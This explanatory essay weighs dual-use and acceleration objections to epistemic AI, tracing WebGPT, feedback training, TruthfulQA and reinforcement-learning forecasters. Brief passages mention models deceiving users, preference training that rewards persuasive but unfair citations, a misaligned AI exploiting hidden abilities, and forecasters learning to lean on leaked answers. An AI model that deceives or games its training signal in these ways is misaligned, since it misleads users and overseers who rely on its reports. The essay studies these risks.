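# Objections to building epistemic AI: dual use and the acceleration of AI capabilities

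## What is epistemic AI, and why would anyone object to building it?

Epistemic AI means AI systems or tools meant to help people form accurate beliefs and make better decisions. "Epistemic" means relating to knowledge. Nearly all of these tools run on a language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, which is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and answer questions. The field has no sharp boundary, since any chatbot that answers a question correctly helps someone form an accurate belief, but forecasters, deep-research agents and argument mappers clearly belong to it.

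The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked an AI forecaster (a system that puts probabilities on future events) whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It used several subagents (copies of the model given narrower tasks), cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%, in five minutes and for $8. A human superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of prediction, told him 5 to 10%. By November, AI forecasters equalled or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, according to Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reported that professional forecasters at the forecasting site Metaculus were still ahead of the AIs over the summer, but by a margin so small that it amounts to a tie.

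A deep-research agent finds and reads many sources and combines them into a report, without step-by-step direction. A civil servant might ask one what happened in every country that taxed sugar and get a referenced review the same morning.

An argument mapper lays out the claims on each side of a disputed question, the reasons for each claim and the evidence for each reason, so that readers can find the exact point of disagreement. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes a related system that plans a case, selects traceable evidence and writes rebuttals. Its builders warn in the paper that someone could combine these steps with user profiling to produce arguments that target each person's vulnerabilities.

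### What the advocates hope for

Lukas Finnveden made the case for the field in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. He argued that almost nobody with power wants AI systems to seize control from humanity, and almost nobody wants extinction, so if either happens, the most likely cause is a mistake by people who underestimated the risk. He wrote that his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover would more than halve if people held reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger. This is his personal judgement, not the result of a calculation, but it explains the enthusiasm for the field, since few other projects could offer such a large reduction in risk.

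Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, added that when AI improves quickly, getting a good warning system a few months sooner can mean having it before the danger arrives. They hoped for better forecasts of new technologies, fact-checking that would show people what to trust, and help with moral questions that humanity might otherwise get badly wrong. They thought perhaps 30% of people working on threats to humanity's survival should switch to speeding up helpful AI applications, including epistemic ones.

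### How the tools work, and how anyone can tell

Much recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a problem, an automatic checker scores each one, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This method needs ground truth, an independent fact against which the checker can score an answer. Mathematics and programming have plenty of it. Forecasting has it too, but only after it is clear whether the event happened. Finnveden imagined a process in which some AI systems write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others forecast the answers, and others read the paper the next day and score the forecasts.

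An argument mapper has no such marker. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* notes that it is hard to specify what makes a clarification "actually clarifying, rather than just satisfying". A tool trained on readers' approval may become more persuasive instead of more truthful. In a comment on *AI for epistemics*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that AI was already advancing faster in maths, coding and manipulation than in philosophy and long-range strategy.

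Developers can also improve a tool without changing the model by writing a scaffold, which is software that guides a language model through steps such as search, estimation and checking. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a scaffold from the company Cassi AI. The scaffold breaks a question into sub-questions, runs searches, discards stale or irrelevant results, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model read their reasoning and produce a final forecast. Alexander relayed an estimate from Metaculus that such scaffolds were worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. On that estimate, the plain model catches up in about nine months. This is an example of swamping, the term in this literature for a project losing its effect when better base models or larger commercial efforts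 overtake it.

The usual measure of a forecaster is the Brier score. For each question, take the probability *p* that the forecaster gave, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and square the difference. The score is the average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Suppose a ministry's forecaster answered four questions last year:

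| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament passes the housing bill by June | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Unemployment ends the year above 6% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |
| The port strike lasts more than a month | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| The central bank cuts interest rates by autumn | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |

The errors add up to 0.50, an average of 0.125 over the four questions. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, so the forecaster did better than uninformed guessing, even though the strike question added more error than the other three combined. For scale, Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* gives 0.117 for a leading model from October 2024 and 0.102 for one run a year later. The institute adjusts its scores for question difficulty, so they are not directly comparable with the ministry's 0.125.

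The Brier score squares the forecaster's error so that honest reporting gets the best expected score. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who reports 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 0.95 can expect a worse score of about 0.27. In general, reporting *p* when the true chance is *q* adds (*p* − *q*)² to an honest forecaster's expected score, so the penalty is zero only when *p* equals *q*. This also makes the Brier score usable as a reward in training, which raises a concern because training that makes a model better at weighing evidence about elections may make it better at weighing evidence about anything.

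### One forecaster in four offices

A cheap, accurate policy forecaster would take a policy and an outcome and return the probability of the outcome with and without the policy. No such tool quite exists yet, although companies already sell conditional forecasting as a feature. About a year before Alexander's November essay, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did much worse than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to still ranked AI systems below the top superforecasters.

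Developers promote epistemic AI for decisions such as how to spend a heating subsidy. A ministry might ask an AI forecaster whether fewer households would lose their heating supply this winter if the money went directly to tenants or to landlords for insulation. If the forecaster predicts that paying tenants would work better and the minister changes the bill, some people will stay warm who otherwise would not have.

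An opposition campaign buys the same subscription and asks how support for the subsidy would change if it ran an advertisement about fraud, one about immigration, or one about energy companies' profits. Alexander expects political consultants to ask this kind of question. The campaign doesn't have to modify the tool, and it never asks whether the advertisements are true.

A hedge fund profits by knowing before anyone else whether the bill will pass, so it has every reason to keep a good forecaster to itself. The advantage can be large but brief. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the betting site Kalshi, and that he could not repeat it, partly because others had begun to compete with similar systems.

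When an AI laboratory uses the forecaster, no subsidy is involved. The laboratory asks which of forty proposed training runs is most likely to improve its next model, and saves the cost of the other thirty-nine. It might also ask how likely the new model is to deceive its users, and act on the answer. Unlike the other customers, it can also study the forecaster's training method and use it on its own models.

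The customers critics fear most, frontier AI companies, are also the ones advocates most want to reach. Finnveden wants these companies among the first users because their decisions matter so much, and he suggests starting epistemic projects inside them.

### An advocate's own list of failures

Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting tools at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, wrote down most of this in June 2024. In *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting & Epistemics*, Gooen argued for the field and listed three ways in which people could put better forecasting to bad use:

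- AI acceleration. AI developers might use the tools to build more capable systems and ignore what the same tools could teach them about safety. Gooen thought this an unlikely net result, since developers would have to grow wiser about making AI but not about making it safe, and so would everyone in a position to stop them.
- Malicious governments. A government such as China's or North Korea's could use better forecasts to control its population. Gooen expected some damage here, and expected improvements in other governments to outweigh it.
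- Malicious corporations. A company might predict its customers far better than they could predict themselves or the company. He wanted governments to step in, and epistemic advances to reach people equitably.

His answer on acceleration relies on the idea that people who can get good advice will take all of it. Alexander supplies a counterexample. He asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, a cause his own movement had funded, and got probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. He decided the question was probably outside their competence and carried on. He may well be right, but a laboratory could accept the forecasts about training runs and dismiss the forecasts about risk in the same way.

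### The two arguments, premise by premise

Critics tend to run two objections together, and they need different evidence. Call the first the empowerment argument:

1. A tool that produces accurate forecasts or sound strategy works as well for users with bad aims as for users with good ones.
2. Persuaders, strategists and narrow groups will gain more from it than the people they want to manipulate or outmanoeuvre.
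3. The harm they do with that advantage exceeds the good that everyone else does with the tool.
4. They would not have had the advantage, or not so soon, if nobody had set out to build epistemic AI.
5. Therefore people who want a wiser society should not build it.

The acceleration argument would stand even if every user were a saint:

1. The methods, data and skills that make a good epistemic tool also make AI more capable in general, or make AI researchers faster.
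2. Building epistemic AI therefore brings more capable AI closer, and by more than would have happened anyway.
3. Powerful AI is more dangerous the sooner it comes, because safety research, law and institutions have had less time to prepare.
4. That cost exceeds the benefit of having epistemic AI earlier.
5. Therefore people who worry about powerful AI should not build it.

Both objections are serious, and advocates have conceded parts of each. One of them, Gooen, saw no clear line between technology for AI forecasting and improvements that make language models better reasoners in general. On empowerment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) raises the possibility that even if both sides of a contest have equal access to the best systems, power could still flow to the companies that supply them.

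### Where the replies bite

The most common reply is that the benefits outweigh the side effects. Someone who gives this reply can accept nearly everything above and reject only the step from "this does harm" to "this does more harm than good". Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt weigh the two with some care in Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They compare the expected benefit of having the application sooner with how much better prepared the world would be if AI in general arrived later. They count any speed-up of AI as a real harm, but they think that harm is very small for tools far from the core of AI research, such as automated negotiators. They do not make the same claim about tools that automate research.

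Others hold that understanding the world can advance separately from building AI, denying that the two share most of their methods and skills. Finnveden gives a related reply in *Project ideas*. He prefers projects that draw out abilities a model already has over projects that give it new ones, since a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend) could use its hidden abilities whether or not humans had learned to use them. The distinction is useful, but it is a weaker answer to the empowerment argument, since a campaign could benefit from renting either kind of ability.

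One reply is that the capabilities are arriving anyway. This rejects the assumption in each argument that they would arrive later, or not at all, without the project, but it also raises the question of what the project was for.

A fourth reply, which applies only to the empowerment argument, is that narrow groups do not gain most. Rose Hadshar's *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power* (2026) points out that would-be autocrats have often needed a majority in a referendum or a legislature, and that these are hard to assemble when voters correctly understand their own interests. She allows an exception for an executive already strong enough to act first and be unpopular afterwards.

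### Differential development

Most of the replies rest on an older idea called differential development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of, or faster than, dangerous ones. Its supporters care more about the order in which technologies arrive than about the overall pace. Slowing the dangerous technology could in principle change that order, but Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt prefer speeding up the protective one because this makes fewer enemies and needs nobody's permission. A critic will notice that a team that needs nobody's permission can also make dangerous AI capabilities arrive sooner, without consulting the people affected.

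Suppose a dangerous capability would arrive in month 24 and the tool that protects against it in month 27. A project brings the tool forward by six months, to month 21. If the same work also brings the danger forward by two months, to month 22, the tool still arrives first. If it brings the danger forward by four months, to month 20, the danger arrives first and the project has failed at its own goal. In general, the strategy works only if the project brings the tool forward by more than the original gap plus the time by which it brings the danger forward.

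Even in the successful case, the danger came two months early. The forecaster was ready for it, but the legislature, which worked no faster than before, had two months less to prepare.

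## Have truthfulness and research-assistant projects sped up AI before?

Safety-minded researchers have been building truthful models and research assistants since about 2018, and several of their methods ended up in products that hundreds of millions of people use. That alone doesn't prove counterfactual acceleration, meaning that something arrived earlier than it would have without a given project. A product may resemble an earlier research project without drawing on it. Even where the product's builders credit the project, someone else might have done the same work a few months later.

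### WebGPT

The closest predecessor of today's research assistants is OpenAI's WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021). It was a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, that was taught to look things up with a text-only web browser. At each step the model read a summary of the question and the current page, then issued one command, such as to search Bing, follow a link, scroll or quote a passage. The quotations became the references for its final answer.

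The team wanted references because checking a claim against a source is much easier than researching it from scratch. This matters a lot to safety researchers because people who can't tell whether an answer is true can't train a model to give true ones. In the acknowledgements, the team credits two AI safety researchers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, with suggesting the project.

GPT-3 first learned to imitate about 6,000 examples of people using the browser, nearly all of them answering questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. People then compared pairs of answers that the models had written, and the team used about 16,000 of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*, scaled so that

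P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If answer A scores one point higher than another answer, people should prefer A about 73% of the time. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one with the highest score. Judges preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. A model that only imitates the demonstrators should not beat them more than 50% of the time, so the preference training probably improved the answers. It also rewarded the model for choosing references that judges would find convincing, whether or not those references represented the evidence fairly. When asked whether wishing for something makes it happen, WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

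OpenAI gave ChatGPT a web browser in March 2023. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* listed WebGPT first among the projects that had motivated the feature, followed by similar systems from DeepMind, Facebook and Google. TechCrunch reported that the browser searched through Bing and showed the sites it had visited, much as WebGPT did. By 2026, searching the web and citing sources were ordinary chatbot features and made up nearly all of what deep-research agents did.

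The evidence for a link to later agents is weaker. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet* describes a product that combines a text browser with reinforcement learning, which WebGPT's builders had also tried. This similarity is weak evidence of influence, because anyone who wants a model to use the web will eventually give it a browser and reward it for succeeding.

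Chatbots would probably have gained browsing at about the same time without WebGPT. Facebook had published a language model with access to a search engine about six months before WebGPT. But that system wrote a query and received a batch of documents, while WebGPT repeatedly chose its next action, and that ability might have taken longer to appear.

In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Jacob Hilton, who co-led WebGPT, responded to the worry that others would have done the same work anyway. Hilton argued that a team interested only in capabilities would not have focused nearly as much on human feedback. This is a fair defence of the project's value, but it also strengthens the charge that the project sped up AI. The less likely others were to do the same work, the more of its effects, including the unwelcome ones, can be attributed to the project.

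### The quarrel over WebGPT

The argument over WebGPT was about whether the team's good motives had produced a good result. Nobody seriously accused the team of lying about those motives. Hilton told the interviewer for *AI Safety Concepts Writeup WebGPT* that he worried about models "saying false things or worse, deliberately trying to trick us".

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought they had not. He thought WebGPT amounted to reinforcement learning on the open internet, which he considered close to the worst direction AI research could take. Such training rewards a model for acting on its own where its actions can have permanent effects and are hard to supervise. He expected most of the harm to come from other developers following WebGPT's example.

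Christiano replied that the danger comes overwhelmingly from making models smarter, and that web access adds very little. He would rather see weaker models do more useful things than stronger models do impressive things in isolation. He had told the WebGPT team this when they asked him early on. He suggested he would think differently if the project accounted for more than 0.1% of the risk from OpenAI's activities. Habryka thought 1% was a more reasonable starting point, since the project took up 4 or 5% of the company's research staff.

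Neither figure is based on a measurement. Habryka was right that developers would go on to train models to act on the web, but that doesn't settle whether WebGPT led them to do so. Christiano granted that the best argument against the project was that it made browsing look exciting. He could imagine that this made publication harmful on net, though he didn't believe it had.

### Training on human preferences

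WebGPT's reward model came from earlier work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the original model towards outputs that score well. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, says he first wrote about the idea in 2015 and began work on it at OpenAI in 2017. A team there finished a version for language models in 2019. He and his colleagues then refined it until it seemed ready for production, and some of them went on to apply it to products. The method has had larger commercial consequences than any other safety project in this history. By mid-2023 it was a key part of GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2-Chat. In 2026 developers still use it, alongside training with checkable rewards.

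Christiano wanted to learn how people could supervise AI on tasks too difficult for them to judge, perhaps by having AI systems help with the judging or argue against each other. All such schemes involve learning from expensive human evaluations, and before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought even the simple version, in which people judge the AI's work without help, was impractical. He built the simple version so that work on its failures could begin.

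Christiano answered the charge of acceleration by arguing that the method mattered little to companies' profits at the time, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it as it came to matter more. He added that safety researchers were a small fraction of the field and were not trying to speed it up. In a footnote that he labelled a wild guess, he put himself among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, but outside the top 10. He estimated there that he had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, counting his early work on language models as well as feedback training.

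ChatGPT had come out two months before Christiano published this, and Habryka found the timing awkward. He argued that feedback training was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the GPT-3 models that the public had largely ignored. He estimated that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano called this unreasonable until he saw that Habryka was counting all investment in AI, which was $200 to $500 billion a year. Ten billion is 2 to 5% of that, and Christiano was probably happy to accept that estimate.

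They still disagreed about how much a given amount of new investment would speed up AI. Christiano thought that holding back ChatGPT altogether would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was closer to eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into building human-level AI than most AI spending does. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to feedback training, so by his numbers the method brought powerful AI forward by at least four to eight weeks.

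#### How much did the method matter to ChatGPT?

Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train the second but not the first, yet the comparisons he had seen showed only modest differences. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it offered a free, convenient chat window and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. But the comparison between the two models is imperfect because, as another commenter explained, OpenAI had trained the older one on outputs that human reviewers rated highly, so it had also learned from human preferences, by a simpler method.

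Habryka's best evidence is the chatbot Microsoft released for its Bing search engine in February 2023, which became notorious, under its internal name Sydney, for hostile and erratic replies. One well-informed commenter guessed that Microsoft had used ordinary supervised training instead of feedback training. If so, feedback training was the difference between a viable product and an unviable one. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had simply trained the model badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without feedback training did not. Both were guessing. Still, Sydney suggests that average quality, which the OpenAI comparison mostly measured, may be the wrong thing to look at. A large company deciding whether to release a chatbot cares a great deal about its worst answers, and feedback training may help most with those.

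#### Would someone else have done it?

Christiano was sure that someone else would have arrived at feedback training or something equally good, and he thought John Schulman, another WebGPT co-lead, would have done so. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and, according to Kara Manke of UC Berkeley, led the OpenAI team that developed ChatGPT. Habryka was not persuaded, because Schulman was himself concerned about safety and might have avoided the method if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Habryka also argued that Anthropic, much of whose staff came from OpenAI, was the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own version. He overlooked DeepMind, which had trained GopherCite and Sparrow on human preferences before ChatGPT came out. By then, however, Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's team for applying the method to language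 models, had moved to DeepMind.

The two men had different hypothetical cases in mind. If one researcher had dropped the project, a colleague would probably have picked it up. If all the safety-minded researchers had agreed to leave it alone, the delay might have been much longer. A critic who wants to change a community's mind is asking about the second case.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if feedback training was coming anyway, and did harm if it wasn't. Christiano answered that most science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. On this view, the method could arrive years early, giving safety researchers years to study its failures, while powerful AI arrived only days early. This is a good answer if researchers used those years.

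Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up research he had hoped for did not work well with models as large as GPT-3 and only seemed to start working later. He had expected debate between AI systems to become interesting with models about a hundredth the size it turned out to need. Researchers could therefore have worked on something else while others developed feedback training. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact.

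### Supervising the steps

One of the harder schemes Christiano had in mind was to break a difficult question into pieces small enough for a person to check. The nonprofit Ought took up this idea under the name factored cognition. It tested whether people could solve a problem when each saw only part of it, and later replaced the people with language models. The attraction for safety was that a human could inspect every piece of the reasoning instead of having to trust a finished answer.

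Ought applied the idea in Elicit, a research assistant that finds papers and extracts their findings into a table. In early 2023, Ought's staff described a procedure in which they checked a model's intermediate steps, found the one that had failed and broke it down further. This raised the model's accuracy at describing the placebo used in a medical trial from 25% to 65%. Elicit became a separate company later that year, and general deep-research agents now do much of the same work.

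There is little evidence of direct influence from Ought. The WebGPT paper thanks Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's founder, for helpful discussions. Scaffolds that split a question into sub-questions, like the forecasting scaffold from Cassi AI, look a lot like factored cognition, but dividing a large task into small ones is a well-known idea. Google researchers showed in January 2022 that models do better at arithmetic and commonsense puzzles when they write out their intermediate steps, and their aim was to raise scores rather than to make models easier to supervise. Without Ought, a literature assistant built on these principles might have reached researchers a year or two later, but the underlying models would probably have improved just as quickly.

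Step-level supervision at OpenAI is a more troubling case. In May 2023, a team led by Hunter Lightman that included several WebGPT contributors compared two ways of training a reward model on mathematics problems. One model learned only from whether a solution's final answer was correct, while the other learned from about 800,000 human labels on individual steps. The team then used each model to pick the best of many attempts at a sample of competition-style problems. The attempt picked by the step-trained model had the right answer 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the other model.

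Lightman's team saw a safety benefit in this method because it rewards reasoning that a person has approved, rather than any route to the right answer. They also welcomed the finding that the safer method was the more capable one, since this would give developers a reason to adopt it. A critic can cite the same finding as a clear example of a capabilities externality, in which safety-motivated work unintentionally advances AI capabilities in general.

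In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Lightman and others from the mathematics project worked on it, so their experience carried over. It is harder to establish whether the project's method did too, because OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning on the model's reasoning, but not whether it had graded individual steps.

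The best evidence that step labels were unnecessary is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released in January 2025 and that performed about as well as o1. DeepSeek reported that for mathematics and programming it had mainly rewarded correct final answers, and it listed step-level reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. In 2022, before Lightman's team, DeepMind had also compared supervising steps with supervising final answers on school arithmetic, and found similar rates of correct final answers. Reasoning models would very likely have arrived without the step labels, though perhaps a little later at OpenAI if the mathematics team had never formed.

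### Measuring truthfulness, and setting standards for it

Two projects from 2021 were also about truthfulness, and there is little sign that either sped up AI. TruthfulQA, by Stephanie Lin, Hilton and Owain Evans, is a set of questions that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. Larger versions of GPT-3 tended to do worse on it because they were better at reproducing what people write. Alexander's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) illustrates this with a broken mirror. A primitive model's answer is that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced model's answer is seven years of bad luck.

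A benchmark can speed up AI by giving developers a target, and developers did adopt TruthfulQA. WebGPT's developers were early users. Their best model gave true answers 75% of the time, but only 54% of its answers were both true and informative. Unlike GPT-3, WebGPT improved with size. For some years afterwards, developers quoted TruthfulQA scores when they released new models. But the benchmark doesn't show developers how to build a better model, and companies already had ample reason to stop their chatbots from repeating superstitions. Without TruthfulQA, they would have measured the problem less well and perhaps noticed later that scale alone was not fixing it.

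The other project was a proposal for norms and laws. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) argued that society could hold AI systems to more precise standards of truthfulness than it applies to people, and could raise those standards over time. Finnveden, who made his case for epistemic AI three years later, was a co-author. The paper influenced researchers more than it influenced how models were trained. Hilton wrote that it had heavily informed his research plan. Nakano and colleagues, who built WebGPT, looked to it for criteria they could train on, but found a substantial gap between its principles and the highly specific instructions that training requires.

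### Which part of truthfulness is a capability?

In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside offered an explanation of why some of this work spills over and some doesn't, as part of a research programme they called Pragmatic AI Safety. They argued that truthfulness roughly combines three goals:

- Accuracy, which means having correct beliefs about the world.
- Calibration, which means reporting those beliefs with the right degree of confidence.
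- Honesty, which means reporting beliefs as the model represents them internally.

They counted calibration and honesty as safety goals, and accuracy as clearly a capability. They warned that a model that sought the truth as hard as possible would be a general research machine, and that people would probably use it for research on AI capabilities.

Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is honest and perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet. Her expected Brier score is 0.21, where lower is better. A second forecaster says 10% on two thirds of the days and 70% on the rest, and it rains exactly that often on each kind of day. He is just as honest and well calibrated, but his expected score is 0.13. The whole improvement comes from his greater knowledge of the weather, which is the only thing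 a customer would pay for and which counts as a gain in capability on Hendrycks and Woodside's account.

Evans wrote *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research, with input from Hilton and Hendrycks. It draws a similar distinction between systems that avoid stating falsehoods and systems that accurately report what they believe. Hilton proposed focusing on negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that the model could feasibly have recognised as such. This leaves out errors of pure ignorance, which only a more knowledgeable model could avoid. Hilton admitted that the boundary is blurry and accepted some work on capabilities, as long as it didn't become the main focus. He also acknowledged that truthful models are commercially valuable and could attract investment in larger ones. He didn't consider this a major concern, but he saw it as a reason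 to be careful about what to publish and release.

Hendrycks and Woodside's remedy was to measure how a safety method affects both safety and general capabilities. Safety often improves simply because models in general improve, so they said a safety method has to do better than that trend. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, likewise asked researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities. WebGPT does well on safety, because it made larger models more truthful when scale alone was making them less so. It does less well on capabilities, because it taught a model to search the web and write more useful answers, and the Pragmatic AI Safety list of general capabilities includes research, informativeness and access to the internet.

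One forum critic thought the split understated how much honesty research could speed up AI. Companies hesitate to release a model that confidently states falsehoods, the critic argued, so even a method that improved only honesty would remove a commercial obstacle and attract investment. Hendrycks answered that this effect is very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly, and that a researcher who worried about it consistently would also have to stop talking about AI risk, since that attracts investment too. ChatGPT is a difficult case for his answer if Habryka was right, because feedback training would then have done most of its harm by making a model presentable enough to sell.

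## Does training models to forecast make them better reasoners in general?

Hendrycks and Woodside counted calibration as a safety goal and accuracy as a capability, but the Brier score rewards both. The first premise of the acceleration argument holds for forecasting, the best-known kind of epistemic AI, if practice makes a model better at finding and weighing evidence on any subject, but not if it mostly teaches the model how often prediction-market questions resolve "no".

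### How developers train a forecaster

Developers who train a model to forecast need questions whose answers they know but the model has not learned. A language model's knowledge ends at about the date of its newest training data, so developers can ask it to forecast events from after that date, even ones from a year ago, instead of waiting for new ones.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, took 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket and later added 100,000 written by an automated system. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, generated theirs from news articles. One language model read each article and proposed up to three questions with short answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. A second model removed questions that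 the article didn't clearly settle, picked the best of the rest and rewrote any wording that gave the answer away. The team generated about 745,000 candidate questions from about 248,000 articles and kept 52,183 of the questions.

Leaked answers are a constant problem. More than 40% of the questions that the second model picked contained their own answers, although it had been instructed to avoid this. When the team trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions, its forecasts got worse, perhaps because it had learned to rely on the leaked answers. The news articles that developers supply as evidence can also reveal the outcome. A newspaper may update an article after the event without changing its date, and a search engine's ranking may reflect what happened later. Chandak's team therefore searched fixed monthly archives and used only articles published at least a month before the question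 resolved. Turtel's team used a commercial search service, but dated every test forecast after the last training outcome and had another model check the test articles for information that should not have been available yet.

The model then writes several forecasts for the same question, each with its own reasoning, and a program scores them. For yes-or-no questions the reward is −(*p* − *o*)², which is the Brier score for a single question with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Suppose a model makes four forecasts of whether Ukraine's parliament will confirm Yulia Svyrydenko as prime minister, at 90%, 70%, 50% and 30%. Parliament did confirm her, so the rewards are −0.01, −0.09, −0.25 and −0.49, and their average is −0.21. The update makes reasoning like that behind the 90% forecast more likely, because its reward was 0.20 above the average, and reasoning like that behind the 30%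 forecast less likely, because its reward was 0.28 below. This comparison within a group is the core of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a method that DeepSeek introduced for mathematics.

One outcome can't show that 90% was the right forecast. If the true chance was 70%, parliament would have rejected her in three cases out of ten, and in those cases the 90% forecast would have done worst. The table gives each forecast's reward relative to the group's average.

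| Forecast | If parliament confirms her | If it doesn't | Average at a true chance of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.20 | −0.40 | +0.02 |
| 70% | +0.12 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| 50% | −0.04 | +0.16 | +0.02 |
| 30% | −0.28 | +0.32 | −0.10 |

Over many such questions the honest forecast of 70% gains the most, but any single question may push the model the wrong way.

Standard GRPO can undermine this because it divides each difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are, to keep the updates a steady size. In this example, the rewards are more spread out when parliament rejects her, so the division shrinks the heavy penalty for a confident mistake. The average for the 90% forecast becomes 0.32, close to the honest forecast's 0.37. Without the division, it was only a third of the honest forecast's average.

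Turtel's team saw the effect in practice. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. One forecast gave a zero chance that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Without the division, the share fell to 7.9%, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or turned into gibberish, and the team had to add penalties for such answers.

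Open-ended questions need a different reward, because the model has to name an answer as well as give a probability. Chandak's team first tried a version of the Brier score in which a wrong answer at zero confidence scores zero. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.01 on average if the model reports 10% confidence. The trained model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. The team then added one point for a correct answer, which raises the average score for the same guess to 0.11. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers.

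### How much the training helped

Two reports from 2026 extended the method. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained a much larger model, using evidence that research agents had gathered beforehand. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues let the model search for evidence itself during training, so that the reward could also shape how it searched. The table gives model size as the number of parameters, the values that are adjusted during training.

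| Work | Model size | Training questions | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 14 billion | 110,000 | Brier score from 0.215 to 0.190 | Average error from 0.089 to 0.062 |
| Chandak and colleagues | 8 billion | About 54,000 | Better Brier score than a 120-billion model | Improved |
| Thinking Machines | 120 billion | About 10,000 | Metaculus score from 38.6 to 45.8 | None given |
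| Afifi and colleagues | 35 billion | Over 2,100 | Ahead of four frontier models | 30–40% better |

Turtel's team measured calibration by grouping forecasts of similar probability and averaging the gap between what the model predicted and how often the events happened. Its model beat OpenAI's o1, which scored 0.202 for accuracy and 0.093 for calibration (lower is better for both). The team's model scored 0.190 for accuracy, but part of that gain may come from combining seven forecasts per question. A version trained on only the 10,000 Polymarket questions scored 0.199. Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151, far better than every model, though the team calculated that trading on its forecasts could still have made money there.

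Mantic used a Metaculus scale on which answering 50% every time scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. A forecaster who knew nothing about the individual questions and always answered 18.8%, the share of "yes" outcomes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, more than half of the untrained model's 38.6. Training took the model from below all the frontier models in the comparison to slightly above them.

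The result from Afifi's team is harder to interpret. Its model scored 0.254, while always answering 50% normally scores 0.25. Either the questions were very hard or every model in the comparison handled the set-up badly. The trained model also made fewer search attempts per forecast, 2.25 instead of 3.8, which the team interprets as greater discipline about evidence.

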